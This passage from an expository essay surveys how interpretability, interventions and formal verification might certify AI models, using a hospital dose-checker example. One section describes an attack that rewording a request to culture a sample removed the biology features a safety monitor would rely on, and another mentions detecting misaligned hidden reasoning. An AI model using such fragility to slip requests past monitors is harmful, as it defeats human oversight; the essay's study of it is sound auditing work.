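is the usual measure of how easily chance could explain the result. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and with 100 copies it can go as low as 1/101, or about 0.01.

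Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but on this test, no layer was distinguishable from the random copies. A probe that reads "positive sentiment" from BERT may therefore only be detecting which words are in the review, information that a random network also preserves.

Another probe, which predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's representations of their names, did better. The model's learned token embeddings accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had run. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly ahead of the versions with random layers. The model's layers had learned some geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

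This check takes little compute. Twenty random copies are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, and some versions of the test only shuffle labels or scramble a single layer.

### Several explanations for one network

An explanation that passes this check can be only one of several that fit the network equally well. Statisticians call a question *non-identifiable* when the available evidence can't determine a single answer. Méloux and colleagues give a small example that adapts easily to the dose checker.

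Let X be 1 if the dose is too high and 0 if it is safe. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X. The model gives a warning if either of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, warning = A or B

The auditor wants to know which components produce the warning. A common way to test a proposed circuit is to switch off everything else and check that the output stays the same. Three explanations pass this test (see the first two columns of results below).

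| | High dose | Safe dose | Safe dose, A forced to 1 | Safe dose, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real model | warning | none | warning | warning |
| "Only A matters" | warning | none | warning | none |
| "Only B matters" | warning | none | none | warning |
| "A and B both matter" | warning | none | warning | warning |

Forcing each component to 1 while the dose is safe shows which explanation is right, because only the last one then matches the model in every column. Choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't work, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple.

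In this example the auditor knows which components to force. A large network may have many backup routes, some active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them. Exhaustive searches of toy networks have found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even among the smallest circuits that reproduced it.

This matters for a certificate because explanations that agree on the tested inputs can disagree on others. Suppose two explanations of the warning circuit agree on every prescription written in milligrams, but only one implies that the circuit also works for micrograms. An auditor who has tested only prescriptions in milligrams can't tell from those tests which explanation is true.

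*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that they couldn't be compared because their methods differed. An auditor who had read only one of the first two would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

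Researchers can respond to these problems by relying more on causal tests. They can replace a component's value with the one it would have had for a different input, as forcing A to 1 does, instead of switching the component off. This rules out more explanations, but certifying a circuit takes more computation because there are more combinations to test. Even then, a high score for one explanation doesn't show that a rival explanation would score badly. Researchers also have to decide which activations correspond to which part of the explanation, and if they allow very flexible matches, even a random network can appear to carry out the proposed algorithm.

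Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates. Researchers would first state which questions an explanation is supposed to answer, such as "what would the model output if this component were 1?" The error of the explanation is then

L = average difference between the model's answers and the explanation's answers

Researchers would report this error with a margin of uncertainty. If several explanations had equally low error, they would report all of them. Some researchers believe that a network carries out one particular algorithm and that their job is to find it. Méloux and colleagues reply that these researchers also need the approach, because they must have evidence that rules out the other candidate algorithms.

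This would bring explanations much closer to a certificate, which must include its chance of being wrong. The hospital would still have a problem, because the error is averaged over all questions. An explanation that is right about 999,999 questions in a million has a tiny average error, even if the one it gets wrong is about a fatal dose.

Lan and colleagues want researchers to check each other's work using shared guidelines that apply to any study. Reviewers would check whether researchers ran the method on random baselines, reported unfavourable cases as well as good ones, tried inputs unlike those that suggested the explanation, and confirmed it with interventions. Lan and colleagues also propose a public platform for posting failed replications and revising old claims, since much of this criticism is now scattered across forum threads and private messages. They warn against treating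 the guidelines as proof of correctness, and they want such a system tested in practice before anyone relies on it.

### When the wording changes but the meaning does not

Ladner and Althoff tested a different requirement. If two sentences mean the same thing and the model treats them the same way, an accurate explanation should stay roughly the same.

They used nine stand-ins for five small open models: GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion weights. They changed each sentence in one of three ways. A minor change replaced one word with a synonym, a medium change replaced every content word before the word under study, and a major change had a language model rephrase the whole sentence.

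For each change they compared the 20 most active features before and after. Their measure of overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share *s* features,

overlap = s / (40 − s)

so lists that share 10 features have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the average overlap across layers, with the worst layer in brackets.

| Model and stand-in | Minor | Medium | Major |
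|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 (0.27) | 0.18 (0.06) | 0.13 (0.05) |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 (0.70) | 0.62 (0.45) | 0.54 (0.38) |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 (0.62) | 0.59 (0.35) | 0.54 (0.33) |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 (0.46) | 0.33 (0.20) | 0.31 (0.20) |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.49 (0.30) | 0.44 (0.30) |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 (0.47) | 0.42 (0.18) | 0.38 (0.20) |
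| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 (0.54) | 0.45 (0.26) | 0.42 (0.33) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 (0.56) | 0.40 (0.25) | 0.35 (0.21) |
| Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 (0.37) | 0.29 (0.18) | 0.20 (0.12) |

For the GPT-2 autoencoder, changing one word left about 11 of the 20 features in place, and rephrasing the sentence left fewer than five. These figures come from an attack designed to find bad cases, so an ordinary paraphrase may change fewer features, and a better attack might change more. The best and worst results for minor changes both come from GPT-2, so the choice of stand-in makes a large difference.

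The main illustration is a request for help to culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online. At the word "culture", four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B concern biology, including one for mould growth. The only changes allowed were paraphrases such as replacing "someone" with "somebody". The attack removed all four biology features from the top eight, so a safety check that relied on them would have missed the request. But the attack searched all the activations between those of the paraphrases, and the point it found may not match any sentence a person could type. The example therefore shows that the reading is fragile, but it doesn't provide a working way to get a dangerous request past a filter.

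### A provable limit on the error

A stand-in can have stable features and still be useless. One that gave the same harmless features for every input would have a perfect overlap of 1, so Ladner and Althoff also measured how closely each stand-in matches the model.

They take a region H that contains the model's activations for a sentence, for its paraphrases and for every point in between. A stand-in is *δ-equivalent* to the model on this region if, for every point *h* in H,

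- for an autoencoder, no entry of h − SAE(h) is larger than δ in size;
- for a transcoder, no entry of MLP(h) − TC(h) is larger than δ in size.

Here SAE(*h*) and TC(*h*) are the outputs of the two kinds of stand-in, and MLP(*h*) is the output of the layer's real neurons. A δ of zero would mean a perfect copy.

Nobody can test every point in H, because there are infinitely many. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier, a program that passes the whole region through both networks at once and calculates an upper bound on the difference. An attack searches for the largest difference it can find. If the attack finds a difference of 0.6 and the verifier proves that none exceeds 0.9, δ is between 0.6 and 0.9.

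Ladner and Althoff proved a typical error limit δ below 1 for the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 1. The paraphrases moved the model's own activations by similar amounts, so the stand-in's error can be as large as the change the auditor is trying to observe. Both the proven limit and the differences found by the attack grew in later layers, so the increase can't be due only to the verifier overestimating the error. Ladner and Althoff think the later stand-ins are arguably too inaccurate to interpret at all.

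They then retrained the layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the difference across the whole region, which reduced the proven limit by about 90%. The new autoencoder also used about 14 features at a time on average, 81% fewer than before, so its explanations are shorter as well as more accurate.

Yet only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proven to stay on the list across the whole region. To prove that a feature stays, the verifier works out the lowest value it can take, then checks that fewer than 20 other features could reach that value.

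The unstable features may come from the underlying model rather than the stand-in. The model changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the minor paraphrases. An accurate explanation should change when the model's behavior changes, and Ladner and Althoff think it reasonable to attribute the unstable features to the model. One way to check would be to measure the overlap only for paraphrases that leave the prediction unchanged, although a model can also predict the same word through a different computation.

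These limits are full certificates because they state their assumptions exactly and hold for every point in the region. To Ladner and Althoff's knowledge, they are the first formal guarantees for this kind of interpretability in large language models. But each one covers only a single layer and a small set of variations on one sentence. A small δ also shows only that the stand-in computes nearly the same thing as the model, not that its features are labelled correctly. A feature labelled "mould growth" could still respond to something else.

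### From sparse autoencoders back to neurons

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Simple probes trained directly on the model's activations did better than probes that used autoencoder features, especially on kinds of prompt missing from the training data. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Its result is what one would expect if autoencoders fail to reconstruct some of the information in the activations that the task needs.

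Anthropic's team has also changed direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Part of the reason is urgency, since newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The change therefore isn't an admission that the original aim was impossible.

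Other researchers have gone back to single neurons. An auditor who could read neurons directly would need no stand-in and face no reconstruction error. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they traced circuits on the neurons themselves.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped produce some of that evidence, and in 2023 worked on an OpenAI project that could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined. The essay estimates that about 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

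Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may have first detected one thing, then related ones as training went on. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying too much on the 90% figure, which depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more precise tests. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Using only a neuron's description, a language model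 could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real.

A study from Anthropic's fellows programme supports part of this view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John the Evangelist, and adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts are spread across many neurons, but that these neurons generally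 represent concepts related to the fact.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that readable neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind had found much the same for autoencoder features.

How much the auditor would have to read also matters. In the blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. The post reports that in the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed per token rises about twentyfold.

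Another blogger's objection matters more for a certificate. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts much of the new work but points out that the field set out to explain and predict unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. It therefore matters which prompts the evidence comes from, because a description that is accurate on ordinary text may miss a role that the neuron plays only rarely. Tigges and colleagues themselves found such a case in a neuron for Colorado, which occasionally has a second role to do with tornadoes.

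## What experiments on a model's parts can certify, and at what cost

A certificate must give the chance that its claim is wrong, but few published explanations of a model's parts do this. Lan and colleagues think this is partly why safety-critical fields such as medicine make little use of interpretability findings, since the people who might rely on a finding cannot certify it. In 2026 researchers showed how to attach an error rate to some claims about a model's parts, and what resources this requires.

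### Swapping activations between two prompts

Much of this work uses one standard task. A language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer changes to "John".

To find the attention heads that carry the answer, researchers run the model on both prompts and record each head's output. Then they rerun the first prompt, but at the last word they replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads with those from the second prompt. The intervention succeeds if the model now prefers "John", and the set's success rate is the share of prompt pairs on which it succeeds. When researchers say that three heads "suffice", they mean that replacing those heads' outputs is enough to change the answer while the rest of the model runs as usual, not that the three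 heads could do the task on their own.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how to put a margin of error on scores from interventions like these, for an already proposed circuit. Researchers often check the results as they come in and stop when the score looks good, which makes an ordinary 95% confidence interval too optimistic because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky score. Asiaee uses intervals that hold at every point in the test simultaneously, so a researcher can stop at any time. A circuit of 13 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small restored about 97% of the model's preference for the right name after Asiaee had corrupted the prompt. Certifying that the true average is at least 90% took 102 runs.

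The score depends on how severe the interventions are. Asiaee swapped internal values at random while comparing a small network that classifies handwritten digits to a simplified version that kept half the neurons in one layer. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A certificate for one of these figures doesn't cover the other. Asiaee also warns that the method doesn't show that the chosen score captures the real mechanism.

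### What sets the price of a claim

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, ask more generally which claims about a network's workings an experiment can settle, and how many interventions it takes.

Consider all the possible networks for which a claim is false. Most would produce results so unlike the real network's that a few trials would rule them out. The hardest to rule out is the one whose results look most like the real ones. The *information distance*, D*, is the average amount of evidence that one trial gives against this closest rival. In symbols,

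D* = max over *w* of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ · KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

Here θ is the real network and θ′ is any network that would make the claim false. Each *a* is a type of intervention, wₐ is the share of trials that use it, and Pₐ gives the probabilities of its possible results. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly a result favours θ over θ′ on average. The minimum selects the θ′ that is hardest to distinguish from θ, and the maximum selects the best way to divide the trials among interventions.

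Let α be the highest chance of certifying a false claim that the auditor will accept. He and colleagues prove that any method sure to certify a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

ln(1/α) / D*

interventions. They also prove that an auditor who knows nothing about the network in advance can get close to this minimum when α is very small.

Suppose a set of heads succeeds 94% of the time, and the auditor wants to certify that its success rate is above 90%, with α = 0.05. The closest rival is a set that succeeds exactly 90% of the time. A success is 0.94/0.90, or 1.04 times, as likely from the real set as from the rival. A failure is only 0.06/0.10, or 0.6 times, as likely. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios gives

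D* = 0.94 · ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 · ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102

The auditor needs evidence of 20 to 1, because 1/α = 20. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the minimum is 3.0/0.0102, or about 290 interventions.

If the set succeeds 91% of the time instead, D* falls to about 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,200 interventions. D* shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold, so a gap a quarter as wide requires about 18 times as many interventions here. An auditor who can run only 1,000 interventions has at most a 42% chance of certifying the 91% set, whatever the method.

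Real audits need more interventions than the minimum, partly because the auditor doesn't know which set to test. In simulated audits of a small network with 42 candidate sets, these two gaps typically required about 1,280 and 22,500 interventions.

### When no number of trials is enough

If D* is zero, some network for which the claim is false gives exactly the same results as the real one, so no number of trials can distinguish the two. An auditor who can see only a model's answers faces this problem when the model has a dangerous property that its answers give no evidence of.

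The same thing can happen without any deception. He and colleagues built two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one that passes a signal along a chain. An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output two steps later gets each output with the same probability from both networks, so no number of these tests can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gives 20-to-1 evidence about which network is being tested after about 17 trials.

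Recording some of a network's units may not reveal how accurately the others work. In a network of five units, the experimenters recorded three and left two hidden. However long they recorded, the results depended only on the product of two numbers that measure how accurately the hidden units work, so the recordings couldn't distinguish values of 0.8 and 0.4 from values of 0.64 and 0.5. Setting one of the hidden units by hand makes it possible to distinguish them. An outside auditor who receives recordings of some activations but can't intervene could face the same problem.

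### One example is cheap, but ruling out every exception is not

"Some set of three heads suffices" is an existence claim, so the auditor has to find only one set that works. Establishing the claim takes roughly as much work as testing that set.

The search for a set of parts can involve an enormous number of possibilities, up to about 10²⁶ sets in one group of audits. This adds almost nothing to the number of trials needed for a certificate, because the auditor has to correct only for the sets that the search proposes. The first proposed set gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on, so the weights never add up to more than one. The auditor counts only evidence collected after a set was proposed, and certifies the claim when the weighted evidence reaches 20. On its own, the first set would need evidence of 40 to 1, and the third would need 240 to 1. Because the number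 of trials grows with the logarithm of these figures, the third set needs only about 50% more trials than the first.

To show that no smaller set suffices, an auditor must rule out every smaller set, and the interventions add up. Most sets can be ruled out after two failures, because a set that worked at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time. At two interventions per head, a model with 336 heads needs at least 672 to rule out each head on its own. In the models that He and colleagues audited, this step took between 672 and 2,560 interventions.

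A model with 336 attention heads has 56,280 pairs of heads. Ruling out every pair took about 110,000 interventions, two per pair, and about 330,000 in a model with 576 heads. At two interventions per set, ruling out the smaller model's 6.3 million sets of three heads would take more than 12 million interventions, and ruling out its 35 billion sets of five would take about 70 billion. Showing that a model contains no hidden fault also requires ruling out every possibility, and the auditor may not even be able to list them all.

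### Equal accuracy, different circuits

Ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model with 144 heads, suggest that it is risky for an auditor to save some of this work by reusing results from a similar model. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The table shows how the ten finished models do the task with the names, at a threshold of 90%.

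| Run | Accuracy | Success rate of best single head | Heads in smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1 |
| Seed 8 | 97.9% | 97.8% | 1 |
| Seed 9 | 96.0% | 88.9% | 2 |
| Seed 1 | 98.1% | 86.5% | 2 |
| Seed 7 | 98.5% | 67.3% | 2 |
| Seed 6 | 98.9% | 61.4% | 2 |
| Seed 3 | 90.6% | 75.4% | 3 |
| Seed 4 | 98.6% | 27.7% | 3 |
| Seed 5 | 98.4% | 23.6% | 3 |
| Original | 97.0% | 28.9% | 5 |

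Seeds 2 and 5 are almost equally accurate, but a single head is enough to produce the answer in seed 2, while no pair of heads is enough in seed 5. The head counts up to three are exact. For the original run, He and colleagues know only that no pair is enough and that five heads are.

Some of the differences in the last column are smaller than they look. Seed 9 needs two heads only because its best single head falls 1.1 points short of the threshold. The size of a circuit jumps whenever a set crosses the threshold, so a tiny change in the network can change the count.

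These jumps also happen during training. In the original run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the final step, 143,000. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, the smallest set found changed size twelve times, and the minimum work needed to certify it varied 38-fold. Accuracy alone gave little sign of these changes. If the developer of the hospital's model keeps training it after an audit, a certificate about its heads may no longer be true, even if its test scores stay the same.

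*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) raises the same concern about medical research. It warns against treating a circuit from one model trained on disease data as a definitive account of the disease, unless the circuit reappears when researchers retrain the model from other random starting points.

But different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a simple copying task and varied only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits, and the circuits for rare and common words looked different. Yet connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. Even repeated searches with equally common words produced different circuits, so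 much of the variation came from the search. As a check, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and the same tests found a difference.

This can't explain the single-head results for Pythia-160m, because He and colleagues tested all 144 heads in every run. The heads that carry the answer do differ, but the models could still be using similar methods that rely on one head in some cases and several in others.

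Certifying that one set of parts is sufficient for a task also does not show that no other set is. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that does the task with the names, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits they found have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. Each gets every answer right when the rest of the model is switched off. Removing either one from the full model cuts accuracy to about 46%, so a researcher who had found only one would have had good reason to think it was the only mechanism.

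The answer also depends on what counts as a part. Among the sets of heads that He and colleagues tested in GPT-2 Small, only one set of three heads suffices. Chen and colleagues instead treat the connections between components as the parts, and find many sets that suffice.

Some circuits may not be specific to their task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits across six tasks and five models. Removing a task's circuit usually lowered accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit did. So if removing a "dose-checking circuit" stopped a model from checking doses, an auditor would still need to test whether removing other circuits had the same effect.

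### How often ordinary estimates go wrong

Researchers usually test a circuit on a batch of prompts and report the score. The score is most likely to mislead when the circuit's true success rate is close to the passing threshold. For example, if the threshold is 90%, a circuit that succeeds 89.5% of the time has about a 39% chance of scoring above it on 100 prompts. Testing many circuits and reporting the best one makes a lucky pass more likely. In the same way, a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show activity because the analysis tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests.

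To measure the error rate, He and colleagues took 855 claims about the Pythia-160m runs that were false for every set their search had proposed. Estimates from 100 prompts wrongly supported these claims in 12% of attempts. For claims that were within two percentage points of being true, the figure was 38%. With 2,000 prompts, these rates fell to 3.1% and 15%. The search's own estimates, which a researcher might well have published, supported 151 of the 855 false claims (18%).

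Audits with the certificate supported a false claim in 163 of 171,000 attempts, or about 0.1%. The highest rate for any one claim was 2%, below the 5% the method allows. The certificate does better because it keeps collecting evidence until the result is clear, and gives no answer if that never happens.

These error rates come from simulated audits, in which the true success rates were known. That is the right way to check an error rate, but an auditor of a new model doesn't know the true success rates.

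### Audits with a price agreed in advance

He and his colleagues then audited seven models, with between 0.36 billion and 7.6 billion weights and all trained to follow instructions, on three tasks: the names task, the capitals of countries, and multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. Before each audit, a search proposed sets of heads and a pilot study estimated how well those sets worked. The researchers then wrote down each claim and a predicted cost before running the first live test.

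The audit certified 220 of 223 claims. Certifying a claim took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range, which was meant to cover 80%. On new prompts, every certified set was above its threshold, though five were only narrowly above.

All three failures were about the smallest model and had a threshold of 98%. The best sets succeeded between 98.04% and 98.10% of the time, and 200,000 interventions weren't enough to establish whether rates so close to the threshold were above it. The claims may well be true. An auditor should expect a few such claims to take up a large share of the interventions. Among the true claims about the Pythia-160m runs, the 1% that needed the most interventions accounted for 54% of the total minimum number required.

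The researchers also found differences between three closely related Qwen models that all recall capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. By this measure, the middle-sized model uses exactly two heads, while the smaller and larger ones each use exactly three. The researchers also certified a mechanism behind models' refusals of harmful requests.

The certificates took about 340,000 live interventions. The searches and pilots took 8 million more, and although each of these needed less compute because it reused stored activations, finding something worth certifying was still most of the work.

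### What the hospital would learn

A certificate of this kind covers a particular claim, about a particular distribution of prompts, for one set of weights.

The prompts about names came from only 12 sentence templates and 149 first names, so a certificate for them doesn't cover other ways of writing the same sentence. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best-known circuit for this task failed on some ordinary inputs.

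The largest of the seven models ran with its weights rounded to four bits each to save memory, so its certificates apply only to the rounded version. If the hospital's supplier rounded its model's weights after an audit, the auditor would have to run the tests again.

Most importantly, the claim is about which parts carry an answer, not whether the answer is right. Suppose the auditor certifies that three heads carry the dose warning on more than 98% of prescriptions. This could help an engineer monitor or repair the warning. But it doesn't establish how often the model gives a warning when it should, and the model may work differently on up to 2% of prescriptions. That 2% is 20,000 times the hospital's limit of one in a million.

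Raising the threshold brings back the cost of ordinary testing. Suppose the auditor wants to certify that a mechanism fails on less than a fraction *p* of inputs, and the mechanism in fact never fails. The formula for D* then becomes

D* = ln(1/(1 − p)) ≈ p

and the minimum number of interventions is ln 20 divided by *p*, or about 3/p. This is the rule of three again. At one failure in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million interventions, the same as the number of tests needed without looking inside.

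By intervening on a model's parts, an auditor can determine things that can't be determined from its answers, such as which of two networks with identical outputs the auditor has. But interventions don't reduce the work needed to establish that a model's failure rate is very low.

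## What can be proved mathematically about a network

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, while tests and interventions work only on samples. If its assumptions hold, a correct proof also leaves no chance that its claim is false, whereas the certificates of He and colleagues allow a small chance.

A proof about a network *f* has this form:

for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) meets the condition C

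Before a proof can start, someone has to write a *specification* in mathematical terms. It consists of a set of inputs X and a condition C that the network's output must meet for every input in X. For a network that recognises road signs, X could be every picture that differs from a certain photograph of a stop sign by at most 1% in each pixel, and C could be that "stop sign" gets the highest score. A verifier is a program that searches for a proof. It finds one, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

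### Bounding every output at once

Take a toy dose checker that receives a dose *x* between 9 and 11 milligrams and gives a warning if its output is at least 4. It has one layer with two neurons,

A = max(0, 2x) and B = max(0, x)

and its output is y = A − B. Because *x* is positive, y = 2x − x = x. The true output therefore runs from 9 to 11, and the network always gives a warning.

The simplest method of proof, *interval bounds*, tracks only the lowest and highest values of each quantity. A lies between 18 and 22, and B between 9 and 11. The output is therefore at least 18 − 11 = 7 and at most 22 − 9 = 13. Since 7 is more than 4, the network must give a warning for all of the infinitely many doses in the range.

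The bounds are looser than the truth because A is 18 only when the dose is 9, and B is 11 only when the dose is 11. Interval bounds treat A and B as if they could vary independently. If the network has more layers of the same kind, each taking the previous output as its input, the error grows:

| Layers | True output | Proven bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 11 | 7 to 13 |
| 2 | 9 to 11 | 1 to 19 |
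| 3 | 9 to 11 | −17 to 37 |

The two-layer network still gives a warning every time, but a lower bound of 1 doesn't prove it. The verifier can complete the proof by splitting the range in two. The lower bound is 5 for doses from 9 to 10 and 6 for doses from 10 to 11, and both are high enough to guarantee a warning. Splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, because halving the range of each of 30 inputs produces more than a billion boxes.

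Better methods keep a formula for each neuron in terms of the input, so when *x* is between 9 and 11, they can subtract *x* from 2*x* and get exactly 9 to 11. They still lose precision when a neuron could be either on or off. The graph of max(0, x) bends at zero, and the verifier has to enclose the bend in a simpler shape that includes values the neuron never produces. This error carries into the next layer. A verifier can remove it by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases, but 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

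In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which are built from neurons of the form max(0, x). Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case to find one or show that none exists.

Their argument turns a well-known hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or c", holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can check a clause:

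1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

For a 3-SAT clause such as "x or y or z", ReLU neurons can compute a value that is 0 if all three variables are false and 1 otherwise. More neurons can combine the clauses and reject inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Many practical cases are much easier than the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers did on thousands of problems. One set of problems involves 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Verifying a single property of these networks once took between seconds and days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 properties with a limit of about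 two minutes per property.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties that the organisers set for this network. But some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, and a small input set can make even a large network feasible to verify. The hospital's model has more than a thousand times as many weights as this classifier.

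Transformers are harder to verify. The competition's two small vision transformers had two or three layers and about 70,000 weights each, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. That could be a real advance, but the designers of this test removed cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the test may not expose a faulty verifier. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers on other problems.

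A certificate from a verifier depends on the verifier being correct. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in a test with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a real network rounds its results at every step, and this rounding can matter when an output is very close to the limit. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

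The problem closest to the hospital's involves two tiny text classifiers, one of which is meant to help stop chatbots giving harmful medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier works on a list of 30. The designers generated many rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contains all their lists. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, or find a point where it doesn't. The two best verifiers settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

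Neither result transfers directly to real text. A rewording that the designers didn't generate may lie outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not match any sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. Verifiers cannot yet track a set of inputs through an entire large language model, so Ladner and Althoff bounded the errors of their stand-ins one layer at a time.

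### How understanding shortens a proof

General-purpose verifiers mostly ignore what a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues asked whether an explanation of the network could make a proof shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average the models were right 99.92% of the time.

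The researchers analyzed how one model works and then confirmed that the others work the same way. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, multiplying it by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to into the output. For the input 7, 20, 50, 31, nearly all the weight goes to 50, so the model answers 50.

They then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy over all possible inputs. The table shows averages over the 151 models for four of their 102 proof strategies.

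| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| How the model's parts fit together | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Most of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one fact about the parts | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof saves work because attention produces a weighted average. To cover the input 7, 20, 50, 31, the proof only needs to check simpler inputs such as 7, 7, 50, 31 and 20, 20, 50, 31, which keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most one other. If the model is right on all the simpler versions, it is also right on the original. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

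The third proof avoids checking even these cases one by one. Because the head gives little weight to small numbers, the proof can group all the numbers well below the largest and make a single worst-case assumption about them.

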